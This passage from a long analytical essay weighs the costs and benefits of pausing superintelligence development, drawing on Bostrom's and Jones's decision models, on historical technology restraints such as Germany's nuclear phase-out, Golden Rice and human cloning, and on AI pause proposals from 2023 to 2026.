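The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for short delays. In a population of about eight billion, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate to keep the mathematics simple, but real death rates are low for most of life and then climb steeply. At today's rate of just under 0.8%, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, so a starting risk of 10% would justify a delay of a few years instead of none. For very long delays, 2.5% is too low, since it implies that about 8% of people now alive will survive another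 century, and far fewer will.

Another approach is to count deaths directly. About 31 million people die in six months, or 0.4% of everyone alive. Even if a superintelligence would have saved all of them from its first day, a six-month pause saves more people than it loses if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut that risk by seven or eight points. Barnett would wait one year for a ten-point reduction in risk but not ten years for a one-point reduction, which is consistent with this arithmetic.

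### Impatience and caution

Bostrom's middle case discounts the future by 3% a year. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years that people already expect are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. In the example with a starting risk of 50%, the best wait grows from 9.4 years to about 11.3.

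Discounting has the opposite effect if superintelligence also makes life much better, because people then want the better life to start sooner. At the same discount rate, the best wait is about 6.7 years if life after launch is twice as good, and 4.1 years if it is ten times as good.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won and killed them immediately if they lost. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each extra year less than the one before. In his middle case, having twice as much good life ahead is only about 1.67 times as valuable. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following waits for this case, assuming the 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after launch.

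| Yearly cut in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7.2 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

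Most of these waits are short, and only a high risk combined with slow progress justifies waiting for decades. But launching at the recommended time can still be very dangerous. If the chance of killing everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it is still about one in five after the recommended wait of 8.4 years. The estimate of how much people fear losing years comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds for lives of many centuries.

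### Longer lives and greater wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), the Stanford economist Jones asked how much risk people should accept for the sake of economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year people use it. They must decide how many years to use it.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

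δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at around $250,000 and puts a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. The yearly cost of using AI is then 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. But v rises as people get richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

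How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as it did in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One half | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | One quarter | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | One eighth | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

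If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% of consumption and exceeds the gain right from the start, so people should stop immediately under all three values of γ. The result depends heavily on the yearly risk, which nobody knows, and Jones says he made up both figures.

When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and an average American is already six-sevenths of the way to it. Even infinite consumption would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption, so they could reasonably accept more risk.

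Jones's conclusion changes when people also live longer. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and he finds that large cuts in death rates can make large extinction risks acceptable. Under Bostrom's now-or-never formula, someone whose remaining life doubled from 40 to 80 years would break even at a 50% risk. The case for haste on behalf of people alive today therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth. Accelerationists who promise abundance without longer lives can justify only a small risk, unless extra consumption loses value very slowly.

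Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* let people pause AI before using it. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculated the best pause length. The corrected code showed that some pause was best in certain cases.

### A short pause after AGI

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study. Until then, they can only work with weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and very slow progress from then on.

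Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI arrives. If research removes risk at a rate of 90% a year at first, a three-month pause cuts the risk to about 11%. At the earlier rate of 10% a year, the same pause would cut it only to 19.5%. About 0.2% of the world's population dies of ordinary causes during either pause. A pause just after AGI therefore reduces risk far more than an equally long pause today would, for the same number of deaths.

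In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years. It can also make sense to speed up before AGI to reach the period of rapid progress sooner. In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in five years, but the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on an early burst of safety progress, which is plausible, but Bostrom assumes it without measuring it. It also depends on developers being able to stop once they reach AGI. Pausing may be hardest when Bostrom thinks it would help most, because a company that has raced to AGI will probably have rivals close behind it. He acknowledges that the leader is only a few months ahead.

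Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. In this version, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk, for example, fails a test 30% of the time. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A well-informed observer should then lower the estimate to about 24% if the system passes and raise it to about 64% if it fails.

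The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. Even with tests this crude, this policy does better than any launch date fixed in advance. That is a good argument for milder kinds of caution, such as requiring a model to pass a safety test before release. But the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

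### How a pause can do harm

At the end of the paper, Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could be worse than none. If a pause comes too early and achieves nothing, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help. Developers may move to countries that care less about safety. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a ban on large models, AI could advance suddenly when the ban ends and leave people no time to adjust.

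He also takes seriously the fear that a pause could become permanent. A brief moratorium might turn into a lasting ban, or officials might keep extending it without ever calling it permanent. He compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who is determined to go in but always prefers to wait another minute, and so may never get in. A pause could also become permanent without any weakness of will. If the people in charge are healthy enough to wait a few decades, their successors may be healthy enough to wait as well.

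This supports the stagnation claim with an explanation accelerationists rarely give of how reasonable people could turn a delay into relinquishment without intending to. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this outcome in a world with many developers. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

He therefore judges pauses by who imposes them. A company that uses up its lead to take precautions needs no new authority, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer and carries more risk of misuse. A strictly enforced worldwide prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because the work could not continue anywhere else. Short international pauses might avoid some of this danger. For example, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for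 a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that efforts to bring about a pause could also do good, for instance by attracting more money to safety research.

### Killing 97% to save 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when someone launches a superintelligence. Critics noticed that the now-or-never formula would then count killing 97% of people as an improvement if it gave the other 3% another 1,400 years of life. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, which is 3% of 1,400.

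The critics add that Bostrom's gamble is worse for humanity than the massacre. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone would probably end humanity, whereas the survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild.

Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. He meant only that a launch would raise life expectancy up to that level of risk, and his later models include considerations missing from the simplest one. He also said that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The killings would also leave some people with 1,400 years and others with none, which is objectionable to anyone who cares about equality.

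These replies are reasonable, but the second relies on the distinction between killing people and letting them die, and that distinction also weakens Andreessen's charge of murder.

### Who should decide

Young and old people have different interests in when to launch, which average life expectancy doesn't show. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so launching this year instead of next would barely improve their chance of surviving the year. Under the rule for waiting, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year should accept a launch once the risk has fallen to about 36%. Bostrom recognizes that old, sick and poor people have the strongest interest in speed, and he argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner.

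The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, an omission he calls "shockingly elitist". He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life, and would find the question absurd.

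Bostrom's closest answer came in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, after another reader complained that he ignored the patient's wishes. He said that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. Similarly, people can study the consequences of launching a superintelligence without settling who should decide whether to launch it.

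That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection to an actual launch. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because it would raise the patient's life expectancy. Launching a superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion patients at once, many of them young and healthy. Accelerationists can answer that people with fatal illnesses have not consented to a delay either. A vote might settle the matter for both sides, but nobody has organized one.

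Häggström offers no data on what people want. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible. This suggests that most Americans would tolerate some delay, but Gallup did not ask how they would feel if the delay meant missing a cure for ageing. Most of the people whose consent Häggström wants also live outside the United States.

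### Other ways to live longer

Several readers complained that Bostrom gives too little weight to the possibility of extending life without superintelligence. He modelled several phases of safety research and eight scenarios for how fast it progresses, but assigned no probability to a medical breakthrough, which he says could considerably postpone the best launch date. He thinks that if people expected ordinary medicine to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence might make sense, since most of them would still be alive to benefit.

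A smaller medical improvement would also lengthen the best wait. Halving the death rate before launch, from 1/40 to 1/80 a year, would extend it from about 9 years to about 15, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

Bostrom answered that progress against ageing has been slow, and that a new treatment might take a long time to reach most of the world. He agreed that faster progress would be a good reason to wait longer. AI short of superintelligence might provide some of that progress, which he takes as a further reason why any pause should come as late as possible. But his answer also supports limiting a pause to the most capable general models, so that some of the benefits his model assigns to superintelligence could arrive during the wait.

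### Leaving out future people

Readers most often objected that Bostrom ignored everyone not yet born. He agreed that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. But he thought it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which rival moral theories share power, and that how its members would vote was worth finding out. He added that governments in practice spend far more on their current citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

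Häggström thinks the disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally, and he would have preferred Bostrom to study the effect on future generations first. He also points out that many people alive today care about future generations. That preference should then count even on a person-affecting view, but Bostrom's models measure only how long and how well people live.

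Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. In the example with a starting risk of 50%, people maximize their own life expectancy, at about 910 years, by launching after 9.4 years, when the chance of extinction is 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those 910 years for the sake of their descendants, they could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

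## Historical cases of restraint on technology

Bostrom's hesitant swimmer illustrates how a delay could become permanent, as step 3 of the stagnation claim requires. Finding out how often delays last means looking at other technologies.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett describes three ways in which a pause could become indefinite, each with a precedent. Governments could write it into law, as many have done with human cloning. They could extend a short pause, as Germany did with nuclear power in 2011. Or they could regulate so strictly that the rules amount to a ban, as he thinks the United States has done with nuclear power.

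### Nuclear power

American utilities finished dozens of reactors in the 1970s and 1980s but cancelled more than a hundred others. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators demanded changes to reactors that companies had half built, and construction that had once taken about six years often took more than ten. The two newest reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. Regulation was only one cause. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, interest rates rose, and many cancellations came before the accident.

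Since 1976, California has barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to permanently dispose of highly radioactive waste. The government still had not done so by 2025, so a condition that sounded reasonable had kept the ban in place for about half a century. But legislators in Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia loosened or repealed their states' restrictions between 2016 and 2022, although the country still had no permanent way to dispose of the waste.

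Germany offers better evidence of the harm restraint can do, because its government closed working reactors suddenly and for political reasons. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the ten of Germany's seventeen reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of power plants, electricity demand, fuel prices and weather, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures.

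The closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost output, imports about a fifth and gas about a sixth. The three economists estimated that the extra air pollution caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. As a check, they repeated the estimate with readings from pollution monitors near the plants, and the cost of the deaths was about half as large. At the $7.9 million they assigned to each life, that is about 540 deaths a year, though this method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant.

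These figures come from a working paper that had not yet been peer-reviewed. The peer-reviewed version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths, compared with about $12 billion in the working paper. Both versions are weakest in their estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Without the closures, for example, Germany might have built fewer wind and solar farms. Deschenes, one of the three economists, reports in *Out of phase* (2022) that the results held up when they allowed for this.

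Other estimates vary widely. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total. WePlanet (2026), a pro-nuclear campaign group, estimates 24,000. The group assumes that coal replaced nearly all the lost electricity until 2023, an assumption the economists' model does not support.

The closures also removed the risk of an accident at the ten reactors. Estimates of the cost of Fukushima run as high as $750 billion. At that figure, the closures would justify their cost of $12 billion a year only if the ten reactors would otherwise have had such an accident about once every 60 years, or about once every 200 years if the cost of the closures is at the bottom of the published range. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, which for ten reactors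 is a rate of about one every thousand years. On this evidence the closures killed more people than they saved, and accelerationists are right to cite them in support of the lives-lost claim.

Germany is a less clear example of a temporary measure that became permanent. About a decade before Fukushima, Gerhard Schröder's government had negotiated a complete phase-out of nuclear power by 2022. Angela Merkel's government then postponed the last closures into the 2030s. After the accident, while about 250,000 people protested, it suspended that extension and took eight older reactors offline. By May 2011 it had replaced this moratorium with a version of the earlier plan, which Germany had adopted after a long debate. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. France and China kept their reactors, and China was building more.

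### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is rice genetically modified to contain beta-carotene in its grains, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight, according to *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014). Wesseler and Zilberman calculated what India lost by not growing Golden Rice.

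They began with an earlier estimate that India loses about 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to vitamin A deficiency. This measure adds years lost to early death to years spent ill, with the years of illness weighted by severity. They then used the pessimistic version of a forecast, in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 healthy years annually. If farmers could have started growing it in 2002, a ten-year delay meant losing about 2 million healthy years, or 1.4 million after discounting by 3% a year.

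The argument depends on that starting date. *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*, from Washington University in St. Louis, says that Golden Rice seeds reached a rice institute in the Philippines in 2001 and that breeders were running field trials by 2008. More than 14 years after breeding began, the best varieties still produced less rice than otherwise identical plants without the new trait. Genetic Literacy Project's *Anti-GMO activists can't be blamed for Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise* (2016) quotes the anthropologist Glenn Stone, who attributes the delay mainly to these failures in test plots. Protesters destroyed one plot in 2013, but he and a colleague found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay.

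Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002, and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Because regulators assess each genetic insertion separately, breeders had to cross a single version into local varieties instead of developing many in parallel. Wesseler and Zilberman also pointed out that India, the country in their calculation, was not considering the rice because of strong domestic opposition.

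This is a fair answer, but it does not establish when the rice would have been ready under sensible rules. If that was only in 2010, the loss up to 2012 falls from 2 million healthy years to about 400,000. The rice also had to reach the children who needed it. In 2020, WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* noted that the rice still lacked a company to grow seed in marketable quantities. The Philippines allowed farmers to plant it in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

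Even if the full figure is right, the loss came from delay. In a footnote, Wesseler and Zilberman treat a delay in approval as a temporary ban and write that "regulatory decisions are almost never final".

### Restraints that ended

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that a common gut bacterium might pick up resistance to antibiotics, or genes from a cancer virus, and spread. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the experiments turned out safer than many had feared. By 1978 researchers had engineered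 bacteria to make human insulin, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

The moratorium held up this work for about seven months. It was easy to end because the people who had called for it wanted to do the experiments themselves and had arranged a meeting to decide how.

In January 2012, about forty flu researchers agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year. Although the pause did end, an accelerationist could cite it as evidence that pauses outlast their planned end dates.

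In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, about half of which later received exemptions. Officials asked for a study of the risks and for advice from a national biosecurity board. They lifted the pause in December 2017, when they had a procedure for reviewing each proposal. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

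A less deliberate restraint lasted much longer. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution, including vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration made a rule against such vaccines in 1979, after some children in an earlier trial developed rheumatic fever. It withdrew the rule in 2005 because it had concluded that the rule was obsolete and might be holding back research. Twenty years later there was still no vaccine on the market, so the rule can't account for all those deaths, but it probably discouraged people from looking for one.

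### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, and dozens of countries have since made it a crime to create a cloned baby. Hardly anyone has tried to overturn these laws, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone.

Cloning is the best precedent for lasting restraint across most of the world. Grace points out that countries have also held back from genetically altering human embryos without any explicit agreement, even though altering them might make a country more competitive. A Chinese researcher who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Lasting restraint therefore does not need a world government.

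Human cloning had little to offer. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so early attempts in humans would probably have led to many miscarriages and birth defects, and infertile couples already had other treatments. Britain and several other countries still allowed scientists to clone human embryos for medical research, as long as nobody implanted one. The restraint on human cloning has lasted partly because it is narrow and most people lose nothing by it. A ban on advanced AI would mean giving up a great deal if AI could do even half of what accelerationists expect.

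### How the restraints compare

The table adds one more case, a halt in the European Union's approval of new genetically modified crops.

| Case | Stated purpose | End condition | Length | How it ended | Did other countries go on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Keep altered microbes from spreading disease | A conference on the risks | 7 months, 1974–75 | Graded safety rules replaced it | Scientists abroad mostly joined |
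| Bird flu experiments | Let governments discuss the risks | 60 days | 1 year, 2012–13 | Researchers resumed once most governments had set conditions | Researchers in several countries joined |
| US gain-of-function funding pause | Weigh the risks of more dangerous viruses | A new federal policy | 3 years, 2014–17 | Case-by-case review replaced it; a new pause began in 2025 | Yes |
| EU halt on approving modified crops | Wait for rules on labelling and tracing | New EU rules | About 5½ years, 1998–2004 | Approvals resumed after a trade complaint by three countries | Yes |
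| US rule on strep A vaccines | Protect people from harmful side effects | None | 26 years, 1979–2005 | Regulators withdrew it as obsolete | Research continued, without a vaccine |
| German nuclear moratorium | Check safety after Fukushima | Three months | Since 2011 | It became a phase-out, complete in 2023 | Yes |
| California ban on new nuclear plants | Avoid waste with no permanent site | Federal approval of a disposal method | Since 1976 | Still in force in 2025 | Yes |
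| Golden Rice in India | Avoid harm to health and the environment | Approval by regulators | Since 2002, on Wesseler and Zilberman's assumption | No approval by 2025 | The Philippines, from 2021 to 2024 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Protect children and human dignity | None | Since 1997 | Still in force | No confirmed birth anywhere |

Three of these restraints ended after roughly 3, 5½ and 26 years, so moratoriums do not divide as sharply into brief and indefinite ones as Barnett suggested. Four others show no sign of ending, and one of them began as a three-month pause. The indefinite pauses he worries about therefore have precedents, though an indefinite restraint in one country is far from everyone relinquishing a technology.

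### Why some restraints last

The vaccine rule outlived its purpose because nobody had the job of reviewing it. Officials also have more incentive to delay than to approve. A regulator who approves a harmful product may lose their career, while one who delays a useful product seldom hears from the people it would have saved. India imposed a moratorium on a genetically modified aubergine in 2010 until further studies could satisfy the public and scientists. Nobody defined what would satisfy them, and the moratorium was still in place fifteen years later. Bangladesh approved a similar aubergine in 2013, and its farmers grow it.

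Opponents can also renew their objections each time a decision approaches. Wesseler and Zilberman offer a mathematical reason why this works. Suppose a government fears that a technology will cause some irreversible harm, but expects to learn later whether the fear is justified. It should approve the technology now only if the benefits exceed the ordinary costs plus the feared cost multiplied by

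(μ + h) / (μ + (1 − q)h)

where μ is the discount rate, h is the yearly chance that the answer arrives, and q is the chance that the fear proves groundless. If μ is 3% and q is 50%, the multiplier is about 1.25 when the government expects to wait 50 years for an answer, 1.6 when it expects to wait 10 years and 1.9 when it expects to wait one. Waiting is most attractive when the answer seems close. That is sensible once, but if new doubts keep appearing shortly before each decision, the answer always seems close and the government never approves anything.

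Fear keeps some restraints popular even when they do harm. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture and remember a nuclear accident, but nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

Some companies can also profit from a restraint. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that Germany's nuclear closures raised yearly operating profits by 17% at plants burning lignite, a dirty brown coal, and by 64% at hard coal plants. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, whose higher profits made up for part of their loss and may have softened their opposition.

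Finally, industries that stop building lose the ability to build. Engineers retire, suppliers close, and the next project is slow and expensive, as the Vogtle nuclear plant was. Germany is going further by demolishing its nuclear plants. WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* describes the fall of the cooling towers at Gundremmingen. If a future government repealed the phase-out, it might still wait more than a decade for a new reactor.

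A pause in AI would do less physical damage than a pause in building reactors, because a company can store a trained model on disks and run it again years later. A pause could still disperse a research team, though its members would probably go on working on other kinds of AI.

### What brings restraints to an end

The recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses each made a group of people responsible for answering a particular question. An end date alone gives less protection. Germany's moratorium was set to end after three months, but the government used that time to choose a stricter policy.

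Rivals and customers can also affect whether restraint lasts. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European halt on approvals of genetically modified crops at the World Trade Organization because their farmers were losing sales. Shortages can also lead governments to reconsider. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and fuel became scarce, South Korea put its plan to phase out nuclear power on hold, according to Deschenes. In 2025 Belgium repealed the law that required its own phase-out.

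These cases are weaker evidence against the stagnation claim when foreign rivals ended the restraint. From the 1630s Japan's rulers shut out most foreign trade and forbade their subjects to travel abroad. This lasted until American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that the country open its ports. A worldwide ban on AI would face no outside pressure, so it would end only if people changed their minds, as American vaccine regulators and Belgian legislators did. That can happen without foreign pressure, but it can take decades.

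### What the cases cannot show

Nine cases are too few for statistical analysis, and people with a point to make chose most of them. Critics of regulation cite nuclear power and Golden Rice, while researchers who want AI to slow down look for restraints that worked. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) says history offers "a surprising array" of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who wrote it, was looking for such cases. He has collected about 160 candidates and warns that many need much more analysis. Some may have had little to do with caution. Early electric cars, for instance, lost to petrol cars at least partly because their batteries were poor.

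A technology can also arrive late when nobody wants to delay it. As Grace notes, Alexander Fleming saw in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Anyone who blames caution for a late technology has to show that the technology would have arrived sooner without that caution.

None of these restraints closed off humanity's future, and most did not keep the technology from people in other countries. The oldest modern restraint in the table is about fifty years old, as one would expect if the yearly chance of repeal were 1% or 2%, which is far too high for a ban to last forever. But an accelerationist can point out that past governments lacked the technology to make a ban permanent, so their failure is weak evidence of what a government with that technology could do.

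Grace writes that people who worry about AI tend to treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. Some accelerationists make the opposite mistake and treat any delay as permanent. Most of the restraints in the table lasted between a few months and a few decades, long enough to do real good or harm.

### The safe stasis fallacy

When Germany closed its reactors, people kept using electricity and coal plants generated more of it. Expecting the closures to leave everything else unchanged would have been the error that the writer Anslow described as a "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration". The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accuses some effective altruists of making the same error about AI. Society keeps changing after a technology is halted, so any case for a halt has to consider what will happen instead.

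Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a pattern similar to Germany's when they simulated closing every American nuclear plant. In the simulation, coal, gas and oil filled the gap and made the air dirtier, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*.

The post applies the same reasoning to AI. If companies stopped developing more capable systems today, people would still use the existing ones to spread false information, and employers would keep finding new ways to automate jobs with them. Society would have many of the harms without the extra wealth that better systems might bring. The post also concedes that standing still is not always more dangerous than moving ahead. Both carry risks, and one has to compare them in each case.

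That concession matters because nuclear power may be a poor model for AI. By 2011 engineers had half a century of experience with commercial reactors and a good idea of how many people an accident could kill. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence, and the accident that safety researchers fear could kill everyone. Coal, the obvious substitute for nuclear power, was also already killing people every year. A pause in training the largest AI models might slow progress against disease, but no harmful substitute like coal would replace the missing models.

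Nuclear power is safe partly because governments regulated it heavily. Its low death toll is therefore weak evidence that the rules were unnecessary, although some of them surely cost more than they were worth. The Soviet Union ran Chernobyl-type reactors without the strong containment buildings that American regulators required, and one of them spread fallout across Europe.

Accelerationists can answer that many opponents of nuclear power also wrongly believed they faced an unlimited danger. People tend to overestimate unfamiliar dangers. Early fears about recombinant DNA were exaggerated too, but a seven-month pause, followed by rules that officials could relax, let scientists learn this without setting research back much.

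## AI pauses proposed and carried out, 2023 to 2026

The biologists who stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 wanted to resume them. Some people who want to slow AI likewise want the work to resume, while others would forbid the most advanced AI until it can be made safe, even if that takes centuries. Whether accelerationists confuse delay with relinquishment therefore depends on whose proposal they are answering.

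### From six months to no end date

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, during which laboratories would agree on safety rules that outside experts could check, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company four months later.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a treaty with no end date under which countries would stop all work towards superintelligence and let inspectors monitor large collections of AI chips. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and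 controllably and the public strongly supports building it.

In 2026 company leaders began making their own proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an understanding with China. (An open letter that July had a similar title, *Pacing the Frontier*.)

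On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its most unusual part would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can follow.

Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before developers pass each new threshold. The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that Amodei was asking for too little. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown lasting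 many years.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | Length | End condition | Who decides it is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Six months at the earliest, with shared safety rules in place | The laboratories, or governments if they refused |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, September 2025 | All work towards superintelligence | Unlimited | No fixed condition | The governments that join |
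| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No set length | Broad scientific agreement on safety, and strong public support | Nobody named |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate at which the best models improve | An extra year or two would help | Safety work has kept up | The companies, with evaluators checking them |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of new models to build their successors; models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | 60 to 90 days for each much more capable model, or longer | The wait ends, or the safeguards catch up | A government agency |
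| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress past agreed thresholds | No set length | Sufficient safeguards | Unsettled |
| Lifland, December 2026 | AI research and development | Many years | High confidence about how to build dangerous AI safely | The governments that make the deal |

### Which proposals come close to relinquishment

The 2023 letter is plainly a request for delay. If every laboratory had stopped for six months and then resumed at its old pace, the world would now have something like the models of June 2026 instead of those of December. The letter also includes a vaguer sentence, that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident its effects will be positive. An accelerationist could object that this, taken as a separate condition, might never be met, but the signatories did not ask anyone to stop work until it was.

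Amodei's proposals would also delay AI, though he rejects the word "pause". His November essay calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, AI will do great good, and he believes developers can build it safely. These are close to the reasons accelerationists give. He also takes seriously the claim that delay leads to deaths, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He concludes that AI is worth having but that developers should slow down to make it safe, which is consistent if a year of safety work saves more lives than are lost to the delay.

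In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound everyone. If China stopped as well, the fear of an authoritarian lead would largely disappear, and Amodei would have to base his case against a pause on the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety research. Mowshowitz expects that Amodei would still oppose a full pause, but finds no explanation of where that confidence comes from.

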